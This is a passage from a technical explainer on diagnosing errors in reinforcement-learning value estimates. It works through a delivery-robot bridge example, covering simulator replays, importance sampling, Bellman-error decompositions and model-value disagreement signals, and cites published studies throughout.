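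Fu, Kumar and colleagues (2019) divide learning errors further in *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Deep Q-learning Algorithms*. They use oracles, which supply exact information that ordinary training lacks, to separate the effects of the network's imperfect fit, limited samples and changing targets. Where possible, they also check whether the patterns they found hold for modern deep learning methods.

### What to compare in a replay

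A recorded success and a simulated failure don't contradict each other if the bridge fails by chance, so the team has to compare frequencies. Fifty recorded crossings are enough to distinguish a failure rate of 10 per cent from one of 30 per cent fairly well. If the team takes ten or more failures as a sign of the higher rate, it will be wrong about 2 per cent of the time when the true rate is 10 per cent and about 4 per cent of the time when it is 30 per cent.

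In a deterministic environment, the team can compare individual states, but the result depends on how often it resets the simulator to the recorded state. Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) show in *Biased Dreams* that resetting at every step can hide an error. They let agents act inside a learned world model for 50 steps, then carried out the same actions from the same starting states in the original physics simulator. The model predicted rewards accurately when it received a fresh observation after every step, but systematically overestimated them when it continued from its own predictions.

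A replay without resets can be too strict a test, because the policy can't correct the model's errors as it did in the cartpole rollouts of Wissmann and colleagues. It therefore makes sense to replay both single steps and long sequences, then compare the returns of complete simulated runs with those of recorded runs. If a robot always takes the bridge, its records can't be used to check the simulated road, so a simulator that passes these tests for the bridge may still be wrong about the road, which is the foil.

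### Without a simulator that can be reset

The team can use records instead of some of the rollouts. Comparing the failure rate in the training records with the rate in recent ones distinguishes a changed bridge from a learning error. The rate rose from 10 to 30 per cent when the bridge changed, but was 30 per cent all along in the case of the learning error. If every camera image is different, the team can count events such as failed crossings instead of exact states.

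Estimating a policy's return from another policy's records is harder. Importance sampling gives more weight to recorded runs that the present policy would have been likely to produce. If $\mu$ is the policy that produced the records, the weight of a run is

$$w=\prod_t \frac{\pi(a_t|s_t)}{\mu(a_t|s_t)}.$$

Suppose the recorded robot tossed a coin at every fork, and the present robot always takes the bridge. On trips with one fork, a run across the bridge has a weight of 2 and a run on the road has a weight of 0. On trips with ten forks, only one run in 1,024 has a nonzero weight, and that weight is 1,024, so the estimate depends on very few runs.

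*Revisiting Bellman Errors for Offline Model Selection* (Zitovsky, de Marchi and colleagues, 2023) reports this problem in a simulated bicycle-balancing task where the first reward usually came after nearly 100 steps. A version of importance sampling gave almost every policy an estimate of zero. The results of fitted Q evaluation, which also needs only records, depended heavily on its settings. On a scale from 0 to 1, the three policies it rated highest had an average return of 0.239 with one choice of settings and 0.878 with another. In a simulated mobile-health task, the corresponding figures were 0 and 0.984.

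In three of these four cases, fitted Q evaluation also gave its highest rating to the training algorithm whose settings matched its own. If its estimate matches the robot's learned value, both may contain the same error.

Real trials avoid these problems but can lead to many failed deliveries. Fifty forced crossings would give an estimate of the bridge's value with a standard error of 1.3 if crossings fail one time in ten, and 1.9 if they fail three times in ten. Either is precise enough to tell a value of 7 from a value of 1, but about five deliveries would fail in the first case and fifteen in the second.

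### Locating a learning error

Once the tests point to learning, the team needs to know which part of the learned future is wrong. A belief map makes this possible because the visits in it, multiplied by their rewards, add up to the learned value. The rollout mean can be written in the same way. Let $\bar N(x,b)$ be the average discounted number of times that the rollouts visit state $x$ and take action $b$. Multiplying these counts by the rewards and adding them up gives the mean return, so

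$$\hat Q(s,a)-\bar G(s,a)=\sum_{x,b}\big[H(s,a)_{x,b}-\bar N(x,b)\big]\,R(x,b).$$

This equation is derived from the consistency theorem of Yau and colleagues, who compare belief maps with forward simulations only visually. It requires the theorem's conditions: values are stored in a table, both tables start at zero, and the state and action determine the reward. The rollouts must also be complete and use the same rewards and discount factor as training. For Double Q-learning, Yau and colleagues prove consistency using a separate belief map for each of the two Q-tables.

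Take the version of the task with separate states for the far bank and the river. If the robot's belief map has the failure rate at 10 per cent and the rollouts have it at 30 per cent, the gap of 6 splits as follows:

| Final state | Weight in the belief map | Visits per rollout | Reward | Contribution to the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Far bank | 0.9 | 0.7 | 10 | 2 |
| River | 0.1 | 0.3 | −20 | 4 |

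If the robot had instead learned its 7 from a bridge that was sometimes congested but never failed, the river would contribute the whole 6, and the small contributions from fast and slow crossings would cancel out. A team that saw this would try to find out why training contained no failures.

The differences in visits are more informative than the contributions. Adding 20 points to every final step would leave the robot's choices and the gap of 6 unchanged, but the far bank would contribute the whole gap, because the reward for the river would be zero. States without rewards never contribute, even if the robot badly misjudged how often it would visit them.

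With neural networks, the team has to add another term, $\hat Q(s,a)-H(s,a)\cdot R$, for the part of the learned value that the belief map doesn't explain. The team also can't identify the cause of a gap from the split alone. In the changed-bridge world, rollouts on the present bridge would produce the same table, so the team has to run the rollouts under training conditions to locate a learning error.

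A team without a belief map can find out where the learned values stop agreeing with one another. Along a complete run with $T$ steps,

$$\hat Q(s_0,a_0)-G=\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\big[\hat Q(s_t,a_t)-r_{t+1}-\gamma\hat Q(s_{t+1},a_{t+1})\big],$$

where the value after the final step is zero. Each later Q-value appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so only the first Q-value and the rewards remain. This works for any learned values, including those from a neural network.

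The Bellman error of that state and action is the average of the bracket over everything that can happen next. It measures how far the learned value is from the next reward plus the discounted learned value of what follows. In *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?*, Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues (2022) prove the corresponding result for averages. The difference between a learned value and the true value is the sum of the signed Bellman errors from that point on, each weighted by the expected number of visits to its state and action, with later visits discounted.

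At the fork, a successful crossing gives a bracket of 7 − 10 = −3 and a failure gives 7 + 20 = 27. If three crossings in ten fail, the average is 6. The brackets at the far bank and in the river are zero because the robot's values for those states are correct. This method therefore attributes the whole error to the value of the bridge at the fork, while the belief map shows which events the robot expected too often or too rarely.

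### Why a low Bellman error proves little

A learned value can be wrong even when its Bellman error is small, so checking Bellman errors, which requires only single transitions, can't replace rollouts. For example, leaving the depot earns 0 and leads to the fork, where the bridge has a learned value of 7, so the depot also has a learned value of 7. Its Bellman error is 7 − (0 + 7) = 0. But if three crossings in ten fail, a robot that takes the bridge earns 1 on average, so the depot's value is 6 too high. If the records contained trips to the fork but no crossings, the Bellman error would be zero for every recorded transition.

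The second problem that Fujimoto and colleagues identify, besides missing data, is that value errors in the same direction largely cancel in the Bellman error. With a discount factor of 0.99, values that are all 100 points too high have a Bellman error of 100 − 99 = 1 everywhere. Values that are randomly 1 point too high or too low also have an average absolute Bellman error of about 1, because the errors in the next values average out. At this discount factor, an average absolute Bellman error of 1 is compatible with an average absolute value error from about 0.5 to 100, even if the data cover every state the policy visits.

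One study compared direct minimisation of the Bellman error with fitted Q evaluation as ways of learning a trained policy's value on five simulated robots. The data came from versions of the policy with five levels of added noise. In all 25 combinations of robot and noise level, fitted Q evaluation had the higher Bellman error but the more accurate values. On the humanoid robot with the noisiest data, its mean squared Bellman error was 483.69, and its values were off by 10 per cent of the average true value. The corresponding figures for direct minimisation were 0.07 and 63 per cent.

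The simulated robots and the policy were deterministic, so chance can't explain these results. Minimising Bellman error directly can change the values on both sides of the comparison until they agree, without making either correct. Fujimoto and colleagues did find a strong correlation between Bellman error and value error among values trained by the same algorithm and measured on the policy's own runs.

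Zitovsky and colleagues reply that Bellman errors can still help to choose among policies if three conditions hold:

- The data cover the states and actions well.
- Someone estimates the errors accurately.
- At least some of the candidates have a low error.

Their guaranteed bound on the value error can be much larger than the Bellman error. For example, if the rarest state-action pair makes up one in 10,000 records and the discount factor is 0.99, a typical Bellman error of 0.001 guarantees only that the typical value error is at most 10.

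The second condition is hard to meet when outcomes depend on chance. For a bridge that fails one time in ten, the learned value of 7 is exactly right, so its Bellman error is zero. But the average of the squared differences is 81, which is the variance of the bridge's returns. Someone who squares the differences before averaging them would mistake the bridge's randomness for an error in the learned value.

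To avoid this, Zitovsky and colleagues train a second model to predict the average target and compare the learned values with its predictions. They scored this method in four Atari games on a scale where 0 means picking the five worst policies and 100 means picking the five best. It scored between 65 and 95, while the ordinary squared error scored between 47 and 87. The method took almost a week per dataset on six high-end processors.

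These results are about choosing a policy, which only requires better candidates to have lower errors. They don't show that any particular learned value is close to the true one. *When is Offline Policy Selection Sample Efficient for Reinforcement Learning?* (2023) also concludes that selecting a policy by Bellman error generally requires stricter conditions than selecting one by its estimated return.

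### When a model and the values disagree

An agent with both a world model and a value function can estimate the same value in several ways. Filos, Vértes and colleagues (2021), in *Model-Value Inconsistency as a Signal for Epistemic Uncertainty*, run the model for $k$ steps, add up the predicted rewards, and use the learned value for everything after that. At $k=0$ the result is the learned value, and as $k$ grows it depends more on the model. If the model and the values are both correct, every $k$ gives the same number, so a large spread suggests that at least one of them is wrong.

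Suppose the delivery robot's model predicts that the bridge fails three times in ten. The estimates from the depot for zero to three steps are 7, 7, 1 and 1, with a standard deviation of 3. The estimate drops when the model first predicts the result of a crossing, which again points to the fork.

Filos and colleagues first tested the signal on a small grid, where they left one cell out of the training data. The estimates disagreed more about that cell than about the cells the agent had visited. They then trained agents on five video games with varied levels. After training, disagreement was low on familiar levels and higher on new ones. Training on a wider range of levels reduced disagreement on the new ones. The signal needs no extra networks and is unaffected by details that change neither rewards nor values.

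A large spread doesn't show whether the simulator or the learned value is wrong. The robot's estimates would be 7, 7, 1 and 1 in either case, so the team would still need the replay test.

A small spread is also weak evidence, since the model and the values can share an error. Dreamer, one of the agents in the study, learns its values only from simulated runs in its own world model. If the model represented the bridge as safer than it is, the values would be too high, and the two would agree. Filos and colleagues argue that training on real data guards against this kind of shared error, but in Dreamer real data affects the values only through the model.

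Other warning signals can fail in long simulated runs. Berger and colleagues trained five networks to predict a Dreamer-type model's next internal state and used their disagreement to measure uncertainty. In runs from unfamiliar states, the disagreement started high but soon fell to its usual level, even as the simulated body moved further from its true position. The researchers suggest that the model's predictions drift back towards familiar situations, where the five networks agree. They didn't test Filos and colleagues' signal, but this kind of error could affect it too.

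*Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (2026) reports a similar problem with a world model for robots. Even when the researchers trained each copy independently, the range of the copies' predictions 100 steps ahead contained the true outcome only 15 per cent of the time, instead of the expected 68. Disagreement between copies can help a team decide which states to examine first, but it can't replace comparing the predictions with real outcomes.

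### Combined causes and gaps of zero

The tests give a less clear answer when there is more than one cause. Suppose the robot crossed slowly in training, on a bridge that was always dry, but now crosses fast on a bridge that is often wet. A crossing fails three times in ten if it is fast and the bridge is wet, and one time in ten otherwise.

If the team starts from training conditions and changes the speed first, the value stays at 7 and falls to 1 only when the bridge becomes wet, so the water seems responsible for the whole gap. If the team makes the bridge wet first, the speed seems responsible for the whole gap instead. The clearest report would give the value for all four combinations of speed and weather.

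The tests are still needed when the gap is zero. Suppose the robot learned its value of 7 from the congested bridge, where it earned 10 on two crossings in three and 1 on the third. If the simulated bridge is never congested but fails one time in ten, the rollouts also average 7. Comparing visits still shows the disagreement, because the learned value is based on a slow crossing one time in three and no crossings that end in the river. Fast crossings contribute −2.33 to the gap, slow ones 0.33 and the river 2, which adds up to zero.
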